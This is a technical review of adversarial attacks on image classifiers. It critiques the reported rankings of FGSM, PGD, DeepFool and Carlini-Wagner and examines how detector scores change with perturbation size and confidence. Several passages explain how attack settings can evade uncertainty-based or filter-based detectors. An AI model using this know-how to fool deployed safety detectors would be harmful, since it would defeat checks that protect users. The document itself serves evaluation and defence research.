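Podder and Ghosh (2024), in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the same three datasets and CIFAR-100. Accuracy under FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 was 10% on MNIST, 12% on CIFAR-10, 4% on CIFAR-100 and 19% on Fashion-MNIST. Their comparison of all the attacks appears to cover only MNIST, since its FGSM figures match the MNIST ones. In that comparison, accuracy was 10% under FGSM, 1% under DeepFool and 97.7% under Carlini-Wagner. They give no settings for DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. Although the paper's title refers to convolutional networks, the MNIST network they describe for FGSM had one hidden layer of 128 units and no convolutional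 layers.

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, tested a ResNet-18 they had trained on PGD examples and noisy images from CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 77.1% on clean images, 68.0% under FGSM at an epsilon of 0.031, and 83.0% under DeepFool. FGSM did more damage than DeepFool, which seemed to make the network more accurate. In the other two studies, DeepFool did more damage than FGSM.

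Dang and colleagues added random noise (standard deviation 0.1) to the test images before classifying them. DeepFool's images lie barely past the decision boundary, especially with an overshoot of 0.000001, so a small random change can push many of them back. DeepFool also moves images that the network already misclassifies, sometimes into the correct class. Together, these two effects could raise accuracy above its clean level, so DeepFool probably didn't improve the classifier. An attacker who knew about the noise would aim farther past the boundary, as Carlini-Wagner does with a positive kappa.

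### Success without distance

Zarras et al. report accuracy, precision, recall and confidence, but no perturbation sizes. They mention that people could see DeepFool's changes more easily than those of the other attacks. That is strange for an attack that looks for the smallest change, and it suggests that DeepFool ranked first by making larger changes than it needed. According to PeerJ's *Review History* (2025), one reviewer asked for the attacks' hyperparameters, which the published article includes, and another suggested releasing the code. In the published reviews, no reviewer asked for perturbation sizes.

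Podder and Ghosh don't report distances either, but we can calculate them from the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image quality that they give in decibels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1,

typical change per pixel = 10^(−PSNR / 20)

where "typical" means the square root of the mean squared change. Multiplying by 28, the square root of the number of pixels in an MNIST image, gives the L2 norm.

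| Attack | Accuracy | PSNR | Typical change per pixel | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10% | 22.5 | 0.075 | 2.1 |
| Iterative FGSM | 2% | 22.6 | 0.075 | 2.1 |
| PGD | 1.4% | 13.5 | 0.21 | 5.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.7% | 13.4 | 0.21 | 6.0 |
| DeepFool | 1.0% | 2.6 | 0.74 | 20.7 |

The FGSM row supports the assumed scale. An epsilon of 0.1 should give a typical change of a little under 0.1 on MNIST, because clipping leaves many black pixels unchanged.

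DeepFool's L2 norm of 20.7 is about ten times the mean of 2.11 that Carlini and Wagner measured for DeepFool on MNIST. A norm of 14 is already enough to turn any MNIST image flat mid-grey. These images aren't adversarial examples in any useful sense, so the 1% accuracy isn't evidence that DeepFool is the strongest attack.

Podder and Ghosh also report a classifier loss of 2,783 under DeepFool, which corresponds to a margin of about −2,780 logits. For an image just past the boundary between two classes, the classifier gives the true class a probability of about one half, so the loss is about 0.7. Something went badly wrong in the attack or in the measurement, but it is hard to tell what without the settings.

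The Carlini-Wagner row is also odd because it combines a large perturbation with the accuracy expected of an MNIST network under no attack. All four of its image-quality scores nearly match PGD's. The scores may have come from PGD's images and the accuracy from nearly unchanged ones, but this is a guess. The only safe comparison in this table is between FGSM and iterative FGSM, whose perturbations are the same size. At that size, the iterative attack is clearly stronger.

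Some papers list numbers with different meanings as if they shared a unit. *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness*, a 2025 paper on detecting network intrusions, lists a "perturbation strength" of 0.2 for FGSM and 0.000001 for DeepFool. The first number is an L-infinity epsilon, while the second is apparently DeepFool's overshoot, the fraction by which it lengthens a perturbation of any size. A reader could easily conclude that DeepFool's changes were 200,000 times smaller than FGSM's.

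### A size limit on an attack that has none

Researchers can score a minimum-norm attack at a fixed epsilon by counting the images for which it found an adversarial perturbation no larger than epsilon. This works if the attack minimised the same norm that epsilon limits and its search had time to finish. Otherwise, some images are counted as robust even though the attack could have fooled the model within epsilon.

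The L2 version of Carlini-Wagner minimizes the L2 norm of the whole perturbation, not the largest change to any one pixel value. If it found a perturbation on CIFAR-10 with an L2 norm of 0.17, spread evenly over 16 pixel values, each value would change by 0.0425. That exceeds the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 (0.031), so the attack would fail under that limit, while an FGSM perturbation with ten times the L2 norm would stay within it.

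*FAD*, a 2023 paper on detecting adversarial examples and estimating their strength, avoids that mismatch by using L2 throughout. On ImageNet, it runs FGSM and PGD at epsilons of 1, 2 and 8 but limits Carlini-Wagner to 2, citing the attack's long computation time. Limiting the perturbation size doesn't shorten the standard search, because the perturbation can be measured only after the attack has run. The paper saves time by using at most 20 steps and three rounds of the search over c.

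If any wrong label counted as success, a finished search would rarely reach an L2 limit of 2. Carlini and Wagner found a mean L2 distance of 0.32 on ImageNet for the easiest wrong class. The mean was 0.96 for a random class and 2.22 for the least likely one, so the same limit would exclude many successful attacks on the hardest target. A search that stops early can also end with a larger perturbation than necessary, and the attack then appears to fail if that perturbation exceeds the limit.

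### Ten steps instead of ten thousand

Zarras et al. and Dang et al. stopped Carlini-Wagner after 10 steps, and the intrusion-detection paper after 9. The original evaluation used 10,000 steps for each value of c. Even AttackBench's shortened runs, which found small perturbations on an undefended network, used about 1,000 steps in total.

Dang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01. If they kept the original Adam optimiser and tanh variable w, each step changes w by about 0.01, so ten steps change it by about 0.1. That moves a mid-grey pixel value by about 0.05, but a value of 0.98 by only 0.004, or about one brightness level in an 8-bit image. MNIST images consist almost entirely of very dark and very bright pixels, so a ten-step attack with these settings would barely alter them.

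Zarras et al. don't give their learning rate, so the same calculation isn't possible for their networks. Their Carlini-Wagner attack most likely stopped too soon, though. The attack has no limit on perturbation size and should eventually succeed on nearly every image against an ordinary network, but it left VGG11 with 94% accuracy on MNIST. If so, the differences between the networks reflect how far the search gets in ten steps, which depends on the scale of the logits and the slope of the margin as well as the distance to the boundary. Zarras et al. acknowledge that their fixed settings may have made some of the attacks less effective.

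A fixed trade-off constant c can also stop the search short of the boundary, and in that case more steps don't help.

### One name, several programs

Two researchers who run the same attack with the same settings can get different results, because software libraries implement the attacks differently. Cinà and colleagues measured success rates for several versions of each attack, with no limit on perturbation size and at most 2,000 queries per image. The table gives the range of success rates across versions of the L2 attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks.

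| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.6% | 92.3% |
| DeepFool | 78.1 to 100% | 94.5 to 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.5 to 100% | 61.2 to 100% |

FGSM is so simple that every library implements it correctly. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner involve more implementation choices, which can reverse the ranking on the adversarially trained network. With the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, FGSM succeeds on 92.3% of the images and Carlini-Wagner on 61.2%, but with Foolbox, Carlini-Wagner succeeds on all of them.

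Zarras et al. and Podder and Ghosh both used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The library's version of DeepFool had the lowest success rate on the undefended network, 78.1%, so the choice of library can't by itself explain why DeepFool came first in their studies.

Cinà and colleagues traced some of the differences to the code. Some versions of Carlini-Wagner compute the gradients of the two competing logits separately. This takes two backward passes instead of one, so the attack can take fewer steps within a query limit. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox started Auto-PGD from five random points by default, while the original code used one. The extra starts used up the queries, and the attack's score for L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to about 26%. Neither choice is a mistake in itself or produces an error message.

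They also found five programming errors. For example, the TorchAttacks version of DeepFool crashes on a batch of images if one of the labels equals the number of classes. An attack that runs normally but returns poor perturbations is more dangerous than one that crashes, because it makes the classifier look robust without alerting the researcher to a problem.

An earlier benchmark, DeepSec, had similar problems. It tested 16 attacks on 13 defended models in 2019 and drew heavy criticism for flaws in its implementation.

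### Defensive distillation

Even correct code with sensible settings can produce a false ranking if the network's gradients are misleading. Defensive distillation is the best-known case of this gradient masking. It adds a temperature, T, to the softmax:

probability of class i = exp(logit i / T) / sum of exp(logit j / T) over all classes j

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The first network trains at a high temperature, and so does the second, which learns from the first one's probabilities. Once the second network is trained, the temperature goes back to 1.

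Carlini and Wagner explained why this last change matters. With T at 100, the network has to produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. If the true class leads by 5 after the division by 100, it leads by 500 without the division, and the softmax gives the runner-up a probability of about 10^−217. The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can hold is about 10^−45, so the computer rounds this probability to zero and the true class's probability to one.

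When a model outputs probabilities of exactly one and zero, the gradient of the loss is zero. FGSM perturbs the image by epsilon times the sign of this gradient, so it returns the original image at any epsilon.

In the original tests of defensive distillation on MNIST, the attack success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Much of that drop came from vanishing gradients rather than greater robustness.

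DeepFool failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests because the gradients of the output probabilities were almost always zero. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses logits instead, and it succeeded on every image.

A simple test of this explanation is to divide the logits by T again before the attack computes its loss. Carlini and Wagner report that this fixes L-BFGS, the older attack by Szegedy and colleagues, but not FGSM, and they say they can't explain the FGSM result. Vanishing gradients therefore explain FGSM's first failure but not all of the distilled network's resistance to a single-step attack.

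Distillation moved the boundary somewhat farther away. For a random target class on MNIST, the mean L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2. Carlini and Wagner say their L-infinity attack does about equally well on distilled and undistilled networks. That is fair for MNIST, where the distance rose from 0.16 to 0.18, but on CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.013 to 0.023, an increase of more than 75%.

(One figure in their results must be wrong. They give a mean L-infinity distance of 0.002 for the easiest class on the distilled CIFAR-10 network. A perturbation that small has an L2 norm of at most 0.11, yet their L2 attack needed 0.36 for the same task. The intended figure may be 0.02.)

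A newer example in AttackBench is a network that passes on only the largest outputs of each layer. DeepFool scored far below FGSM on this network, while most versions of Carlini-Wagner still scored well.

### Training on FGSM examples

A network can also learn to defeat FGSM in particular. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes one form of this, called label leaking. An ImageNet network trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images was roughly ten percentage points more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones.

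FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so its perturbation carries information about that label. Because a single step also produces a fairly predictable pattern, the network can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* proposed building the perturbation without the true label, for example by stepping towards the class that the network considers least likely. Accuracy under that attack stayed below clean accuracy, but training on single-step examples still gave little protection against iterative attacks.

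*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes a more sudden failure called catastrophic overfitting. A network trained on FGSM examples may gain real robustness at first. Then, within about one pass through the training data, its accuracy under PGD can fall to near zero while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments at an epsilon of 8/255, training with plain FGSM produced a network with about 85% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. Starting each FGSM step from a random nearby point raised accuracy under PGD to about 45%.

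The collapse is possible because FGSM tests only one point for each image, at the full epsilon. The network may mislabel an image perturbed by half of epsilon but label it correctly again at the full epsilon. Training uses only the full-epsilon point, so it doesn't correct the error. PGD can find the error because it takes smaller steps, and so can FGSM when run with half the epsilon.

The FGSM-trained network in *SORA* looked far more robust to FGSM at 5/255 than at 3/255, but PGD fooled it on almost every image at 5/255.

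Recent work still treats catastrophic overfitting as a problem, especially at large epsilons, where *SORA* and the 2025 study of fine-tuned vision transformers both found the widest gap between FGSM and PGD. *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* (2025) tries to prevent it by adapting the size of the training step. Because of the risk of overfitting, a network trained on FGSM examples needs to be tested with an attack that takes many steps.

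### Warning signs in a strength curve

Several patterns in published results should make a reader suspicious, whatever the explanation turns out to be.

- **Accuracy doesn't reach zero at a very large epsilon.** An iterative attack that may change each pixel value by 0.5 can turn every image grey, so accuracy can't honestly stay above the level of guessing. With no limit at all, it should reach zero. Cinà and colleagues use success without a size limit as a check on whether an attack is working. (They write that a rate "different from zero" indicates a fault, but they must mean different from 100%.) Plain FGSM is an exception, since its accuracy curve can level off on an ordinary network.
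- **A single-step attack beats an iterative one on the attacked model itself.** At the same epsilon and in the same norm, PGD should do at least as well as FGSM. In the study by Zarras et al., FGSM did more damage than PGD to the fully connected network. The settings offer an ordinary explanation: FGSM had an epsilon of 0.2 and PGD only 0.1, and PGD's 40 steps of 0.001 could move a pixel by no more than 0.04 from its starting point. If the settings match and FGSM still wins, gradient masking becomes a serious possibility. FGSM's better results on a *different* model are not a warning sign, because single steps sometimes transfer better.
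- **Accuracy rises as epsilon grows.** A rise means that the attack missed perturbations it was allowed to use.
- **Accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy.** This happened with label leaking, and with DeepFool in the study by Dang and colleagues. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so clean accuracy is an upper limit on robustness.
- **A minimum-norm attack returns larger perturbations than FGSM in the norm it is supposed to minimise.** Podder and Ghosh's DeepFool result is an extreme case. The cause may be a programming error, a poor choice of settings or an unreliable gradient.
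- **Adversarial examples from another model work better than a direct attack.** The direct attack has more information, so it should win. If it loses, the model's own gradients are probably misleading it.

None of these signs is enough by itself to identify the cause. Checking the norm and epsilon takes no computation, and adding steps or trying a second library takes little, so it makes sense to do these before concluding that the network is the cause.

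## Detector scores as attack strength rises

A system can be safe even if its classifier mislabels adversarial examples, as long as a separate detector flags those inputs first. The detector gives each image a score, which should be higher for images that an attack has altered. The operator sets a threshold, and the system rejects every image that scores above it.

A lower threshold catches more adversarial examples but also rejects more clean images. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial input above a random clean one. Suppose three clean images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three adversarial ones score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means clean images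 usually score higher than adversarial ones.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at any threshold an operator would use. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested their detector on Carlini-Wagner examples for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The detector's AUROC was 0.958, but it caught only 7% of adversarial images when the threshold was set to reject 1% of clean ones. Catching 88% required rejecting 10% of clean images.

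Detector scores measured against an attacker who is unaware of the detector do not apply to an attacker who accounts for it, because the second attacker can search for perturbations that fool both the classifier and the detector.

### What detectors measure

The most direct approach is to train a second classifier. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to a middle layer of an image classifier. They made one adversarial version of every training image, then trained the small network to tell the adversarial images from the originals, keeping the classifier's weights fixed. Other researchers train simpler classifiers on measurements they choose themselves, such as the strength of each spatial frequency in the image.

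Feature squeezing, published in 2018, needs no adversarial examples for training. It runs the classifier on the image and on a simplified copy, made, for example, by rounding pixel values to fewer levels or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The score is the size of the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which should be small for a clean image.

Some detectors rely on the network's uncertainty instead. The simplest flags images whose largest softmax probability is low. Another runs the network 30 or 50 times with dropout, which randomly switches off different units, and measures how much the predictions vary.

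A network's later layers turn each image into a list of numbers called features, and a detector can measure how far an image's features lie from those of clean images with the same label. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) combined this distance with several measures of uncertainty. Uncertainty tracked attack strength only in the range where the perturbation was beginning to change the prediction. Outside that range, the feature distance worked better. Together, all the measures reached AUROCs of up to 0.99.

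### Two opposing effects

A larger perturbation leaves more evidence for a detector to find. FGSM at an epsilon of 8/255 changes almost every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels, which is noise that few photographs contain. Carlini-Wagner typically changes each value by less than one level.

But a stronger attack also tends to produce a more confident mistake, which looks more like a normal prediction. Just past the boundary between two classes, the network gives each a probability of about 0.5, which is rare for clean images. If the attacker raises kappa, the logit margin that Carlini-Wagner targets for the wrong class, to 5, the wrong class gets a probability of at least 0.993, and a detector that looks for low confidence will miss the attack.

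A comparison detector measures how much the model's output changes when an image is filtered, so a more confident mistake is easier to detect if the filter still corrects it. Suppose there are two classes, and the wrong one has a probability of 0.5 on the attacked image and 0.1 on the filtered copy. The score, which is the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.8. If the attack raises the first probability to 0.99 and the filter still brings it down to 0.1, the score rises to 1.78. But if the perturbation is large enough to survive the filter, both probabilities are about 0.99 and the score is close to zero.

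Raising epsilon in FGSM or kappa in Carlini-Wagner can therefore push a detector's score up or down. DeepFool doesn't offer this choice because it stops just past the decision boundary, where the perturbation leaves little trace and the classifier's confidence is low.

### Raising the perturbation size

Metzen and colleagues varied epsilon from 1 to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale for FGSM and its iterative version. Their classifier, a 32-layer residual network, had 91.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. They reported the detector's accuracy, not its AUROC, on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, so random guessing would score 50%.

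A larger epsilon generally made the classifier less accurate and the detector more accurate. Detector accuracy was above 80% for every attack that brought classifier accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that brought it below 10%. Since an attacker wants both accuracies low, Metzen and colleagues judged FGSM a weak attack and DeepFool a relatively strong one, with iterative FGSM in between.

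Detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on larger ones, but those trained on large perturbations often missed small ones. In a test on ten ImageNet classes, however, a detector did no better than chance against an iterative attack with an L2 norm of 400 on the 0 to 255 scale (about one level per pixel value), although it had been trained on exactly that attack. A detector trained on perturbations three times as large was 78% accurate on the same images, so they did contain detectable traces that the first detector had not learned to detect.

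Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) covered a wider range of perturbation sizes in *MEAD*. They ran PGD, the iterative attack with a fixed epsilon, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and scored detectors only on images that fooled the classifier. The table shows results for four of their five detectors against PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. NSS is a trained classifier that uses statistical regularities of natural photographs. KD-BU combines the density of clean data in the network's features with dropout uncertainty, and MagNet includes a check on how well a model of clean images can reconstruct the input.

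| L2 epsilon | PGD success | NSS | KD-BU | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 39% | 0.495 | 0.590 | 0.746 | 0.426 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 0.559 | 0.542 | 0.873 | 0.473 |
| 0.3125 | 86% | 0.594 | 0.551 | 0.907 | 0.488 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 0.683 | 0.668 | 0.962 | 0.507 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.844 | 0.944 | 0.990 | 0.537 |
| 1.5 | 94% | 0.928 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.593 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.968 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.672 |

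All four AUROCs are higher at an epsilon of 2 than at 0.125, though KD-BU's dips before rising. The attack's success rate has almost stopped rising by 0.5, so increasing epsilon from there to 2 fools the classifier on one more image in a hundred but makes the attack much easier to detect.

Two features of the test make the relationship between attack strength and detector score look simpler than it is. NSS and KD-BU were trained on PGD examples with an L-infinity epsilon of about 8/255, which corresponds to an L2 norm of up to 1.7, so they score best on perturbations of about the same size as those in training. The set of images also differs between rows, from only the 39% that are easiest to attack at 0.125 to nearly all of them at 0.5.

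Granese and colleagues mainly proposed scoring detectors on several attacks at once. They ran PGD with four losses and counted an image as detected only if the detector caught every version that had fooled the classifier. One of the losses was Gini impurity, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The feature squeezing detector showed a very different trend under this loss.

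| L2 epsilon | PGD with cross-entropy | PGD with Gini impurity | All four losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.746 | 0.689 | 0.675 |
| 0.25 | 0.873 | 0.747 | 0.759 |
| 0.3125 | 0.907 | 0.761 | 0.770 |
| 0.5 | 0.962 | 0.757 | 0.776 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.712 | 0.747 |
| 1.5 | 0.993 | 0.711 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.711 | 0.737 |

The combined score rises and then falls, and the fall comes from the Gini loss, not from perturbation size alone. Granese and colleagues explain that this loss moves images towards the decision boundary, where a detector trained without adversarial examples easily mistakes them for clean ones. A larger epsilon may let the attack spread probabilities more evenly, which leaves less for the filter to change.

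(The combined score is sometimes slightly higher than the Gini score, which seems impossible for a worst case. It happens because the two cover different images. The Gini version never fooled the classifier on more than about 70% of images, and the rest still enter the combined score if another version succeeded.)

Their L-infinity results show a sharper drop that has even less to do with epsilon. Against all the attacks combined, MagNet's AUROC rose from 0.586 at an epsilon of 0.03125 to 0.970 at 0.25, fell to 0.526 at 0.3125, and rose again to 0.980 at 0.5. Of these four tests, only the one at 0.3125 included Carlini-Wagner. A curve of detector scores against epsilon is meaningful only if every point uses the same attacks.

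The same study also ran the L2 versions of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

| Detector | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.570 | 0.564 |
| KD-BU | 0.671 | 0.530 |
| LID | 0.709 | 0.616 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.660 | 0.867 |
| MagNet | 0.511 | 0.505 |

LID, the fifth detector, uses the distances between an image and its neighbours in the network's features to estimate how many directions the data spreads in around that image. Only feature squeezing against Carlini-Wagner scores well. The three trained detectors had learned from much larger perturbations, so their poor scores may reflect that training more than a lack of detectable traces from DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool's success rate was only 48%, far below its usual rate on an undefended network, so its column covers an unusual selection of images.

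### Raising the confidence

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, studied kappa directly. Their detector runs the classifier on an image and its mirror image, then measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. They compared it with the dropout detector and the one that uses the largest softmax probability.

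On ImageNet, raising kappa from 0 to 8 hardly changed the average perturbation size but clearly lowered the AUROC of the two uncertainty detectors. On CIFAR-10, both detectors' AUROCs fell to about 0.5 or below as kappa rose further. The mirror detector's AUROC stayed close to 1. At kappa 0, its AUROC against untargeted attacks was already 0.976 on a CIFAR-10 residual network and 0.966 on ImageNet.

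The ImageNet result mostly isolates the effect of confidence, because confidence rose while perturbation size stayed almost constant. The uncertainty detectors lost the low confidence they rely on, and the perturbations left almost no extra trace for them to detect. A large enough kappa makes the network more certain about adversarial images than about typical clean ones, so an AUROC below 0.5 also makes sense.

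The mirror detector is a comparison detector, so higher confidence can help it. The attack fits the perturbation to the unmirrored image, and much of the perturbation's effect probably disappears in the mirror image. In the earlier two-class example, the Kullback-Leibler divergence rises from 0.51 to 2.2 as the wrong class's starting probability goes from 0.5 to 0.99, with its final probability fixed at 0.1. Bahat and colleagues got almost the same AUROCs at a kappa of 0 by enlarging the image by 5% instead of mirroring it, and slightly lower ones by changing its brightness curve.

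Yang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend. They trained four detectors on Carlini-Wagner examples for a CIFAR-10 residual network, drawing each example's kappa at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29. They tested the detectors on examples with a kappa of 0, new examples with the same mixture of kappas as in training, and examples with a kappa of 50. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features are from the average for a class, adjusted for how widely the features vary in each direction. ML-LOO blanks out one pixel at a time and measures the spread of the effects on the network's output and on units in its hidden layers.

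| Detector | Kappa 0 | Kappa 1 to 29 | Kappa 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD-BU | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.829 |
| LID | 0.445 | 0.649 | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.966 |
| ML-LOO | 0.711 | 0.840 | 0.988 |

Every detector does best at the highest confidence. Scores at a kappa of 0 are low largely because the training set contained no such examples. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested detectors on a single Carlini-Wagner setting, LID scored 0.990, Mahalanobis 0.962 and ML-LOO 0.995. KD-BU had exactly the same AUROC and detection rates there as in the kappa 0 column, so both tests probably used the same images. If so, changing only the training examples lowered LID's score from 0.990 to 0.445, which is worse than guessing.

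Training can't fully explain the higher scores, because KD-BU's score apparently didn't depend on it and still rose to 0.829 at a kappa of 50. Yang and colleagues chose kappas from 1 to 29 so that the network would be about as confident on adversarial images as on clean ones. A kappa of 50 is well above that range. It also produces larger perturbations, and may move the features farther from the clean data than those of any ordinary image.

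This also helps reconcile the two studies. As kappa rises, a detector that flags only low confidence gets worse, because it never flags a prediction for being too confident. One that flags anything unusual may do worst at moderate confidence, then improve once the predictions become more confident than normal ones.

For PGD, Yang and colleagues varied epsilon instead of kappa, and the detectors again did better on stronger attacks. After training on a mixture of epsilon values from 1/255 to 8/255, ML-LOO scored 0.767 at an epsilon of 0.005 and 0.996 at 0.03, and LID scored 0.578 and 0.935.

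### All three attacks against the same two detectors

Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert (2019), in *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, tested DeepFool, three values of kappa and two values of epsilon on the same networks. They compared feature squeezing with their own detector, listed here as the signature detector. It collects the network's probabilities for several distorted copies of an image into one list, the image's signature. It measures the cosine of the angle between that signature and the average signature of clean training images with the same predicted label. A cosine near 1 means the image looks normal.

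Both detectors used median filtering and rounding to fewer levels. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. Confidence is the average probability the network assigned to its prediction, and the last two columns show AUROCs.

| Dataset | Attack | Classifier accuracy | Confidence | Feature squeezing | Signature detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 76.8% | 84.1% | | |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 14.0% | 44.6% | 0.822 | 0.970 |
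| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, default kappa | 13.3% | 44.9% | 0.823 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, kappa 0.5 | 13.2% | 55.8% | 0.866 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, kappa 0.9 | 13.2% | 63.9% | 0.895 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, epsilon 0.01 | 21.1% | 74.8% | 0.889 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, epsilon 0.04 | 12.7% | 78.9% | 0.749 | 0.675 |
| GTSRB | None | 92.9% | 96.9% | | |
| GTSRB | DeepFool | 3.5% | 48.5% | 0.962 | 0.996 |
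| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner, default kappa | 3.7% | 51.6% | 0.966 | 0.998 |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner, kappa 0.5 | 3.7% | 63.2% | 0.978 | 0.997 |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner, kappa 0.9 | 3.6% | 71.4% | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| GTSRB | FGSM, epsilon 0.01 | 42.2% | 83.9% | 0.937 | 0.925 |
| GTSRB | FGSM, epsilon 0.04 | 20.6% | 91.6% | 0.736 | 0.741 |

The detectors give nearly equal scores to images from DeepFool and from Carlini-Wagner at its default kappa (presumably 0). Both attacks stop near the decision boundary, and the network classifies both sets of images with low confidence.

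(Neither attack brings accuracy to zero, probably because both pushed some misclassified images into the correct class.)

On CIFAR-10, raising kappa to 0.9 increases feature squeezing's score from 0.823 to 0.895, as expected from the two-class example. The signature detector's score falls from 0.966 to 0.953, perhaps because the wrong class keeps more of its lead on the distorted copies, which brings the signature closer to that class's average. These kappa values are much smaller than the 8 and 50 used in the other studies, so the table can't show whether either trend continues.

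On CIFAR-10, raising FGSM's epsilon from 0.01 to 0.04 lowers the feature squeezing score from 0.889 to 0.749 and the signature detector's score from 0.842 to 0.675, the reverse of the pattern that Metzen and colleagues found. The larger perturbation evidently survives the filters. An epsilon of 0.04 moves each pixel value by about ten levels, and rounding to coarser levels may preserve or even enlarge a change of that size, while it can erase a change smaller than one coarse level.

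Cennamo and colleagues also tested the filters one at a time, and the results fit this explanation. With rounding alone, feature squeezing scored 0.880 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.526 against FGSM at 0.04, barely better than guessing. With median filtering alone, the scores were closer, at 0.807 and 0.762.

The larger FGSM perturbation is therefore the hardest attack in the table for both comparison detectors, but a trained classifier can detect FGSM very easily. ML-LOO scored 0.997 on FGSM examples for CIFAR-10 after training on other FGSM examples. When trained on Carlini-Wagner examples instead, it scored 0.796 on FGSM but still 0.992 on DeepFool. With the same change in training, LID fell from 0.972 to 0.610 on FGSM but stayed at 0.990 on DeepFool. FGSM leaves a strong pattern, but a detector has to learn that pattern in training, whereas training on Carlini-Wagner examples was enough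 for these detectors to catch DeepFool.

A published detector score applies only to the combination of attack, settings, classifier and detector that was tested, and changing the classifier can affect the score as much as changing the attack. Cennamo and colleagues briefly retrained their networks with FGSM examples at an epsilon of 0.04, then attacked them again. On GTSRB, the signature detector's AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.928 against FGSM at 0.04, but fell from 0.998 to 0.933 against Carlini-Wagner.

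### Counting only the inputs that do harm

A detector's score means little without the attack's success rate, because an attack that does no damage doesn't need to be detected. Cennamo and colleagues made adversarial examples on one CIFAR-10 network and used them against another. Carlini-Wagner examples lowered the second network's accuracy only from 76.8% to 75.7%. With a threshold that rejected about 5% of clean images, feature squeezing flagged only 7.7% of these examples, but nearly all the ones it missed were harmless. FGSM at 0.04 lowered the second network's accuracy to 38.5%, so the 25.8% detection rate against it was a far more serious weakness.

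Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, combine the two quantities:

share fooled and undetected = share that fools the classifier × share of those that the detector misses

If an attack fools the classifier on 80% of images and the detector misses a quarter of those, the attack evades both on 20% of images. As epsilon rises, the attack usually fools the classifier more often, but the detector usually misses a smaller fraction of the images that fool it. The share of images that evade both can therefore peak at an intermediate epsilon.

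One study measured how detector scores change with attack strength for AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Its detectors use spatial frequencies from the image itself or from the network's hidden-layer outputs. A logistic regression or a random forest then classifies the input as clean or adversarial.

| Epsilon | Fools the classifier | Image, logistic regression | Image, random forest | Hidden layers, logistic regression | Hidden layers, random forest |
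|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 15.7% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 29.9% | 9.8% | 13.2% | 15.1% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 24.8% | 14.9% | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 11.0% | 9.6% | 9.4% | 11.8% |

The last four columns give the share of images that are both fooled and undetected. It peaks at 2/255 for one detector and at 1/255 for the other three. At the usual benchmark size of 8/255, AutoAttack fools the network every time but gets at most 7% of images past a detector. (The last row is somewhat theoretical, since an ordinary image file can't store a change of half a level.)

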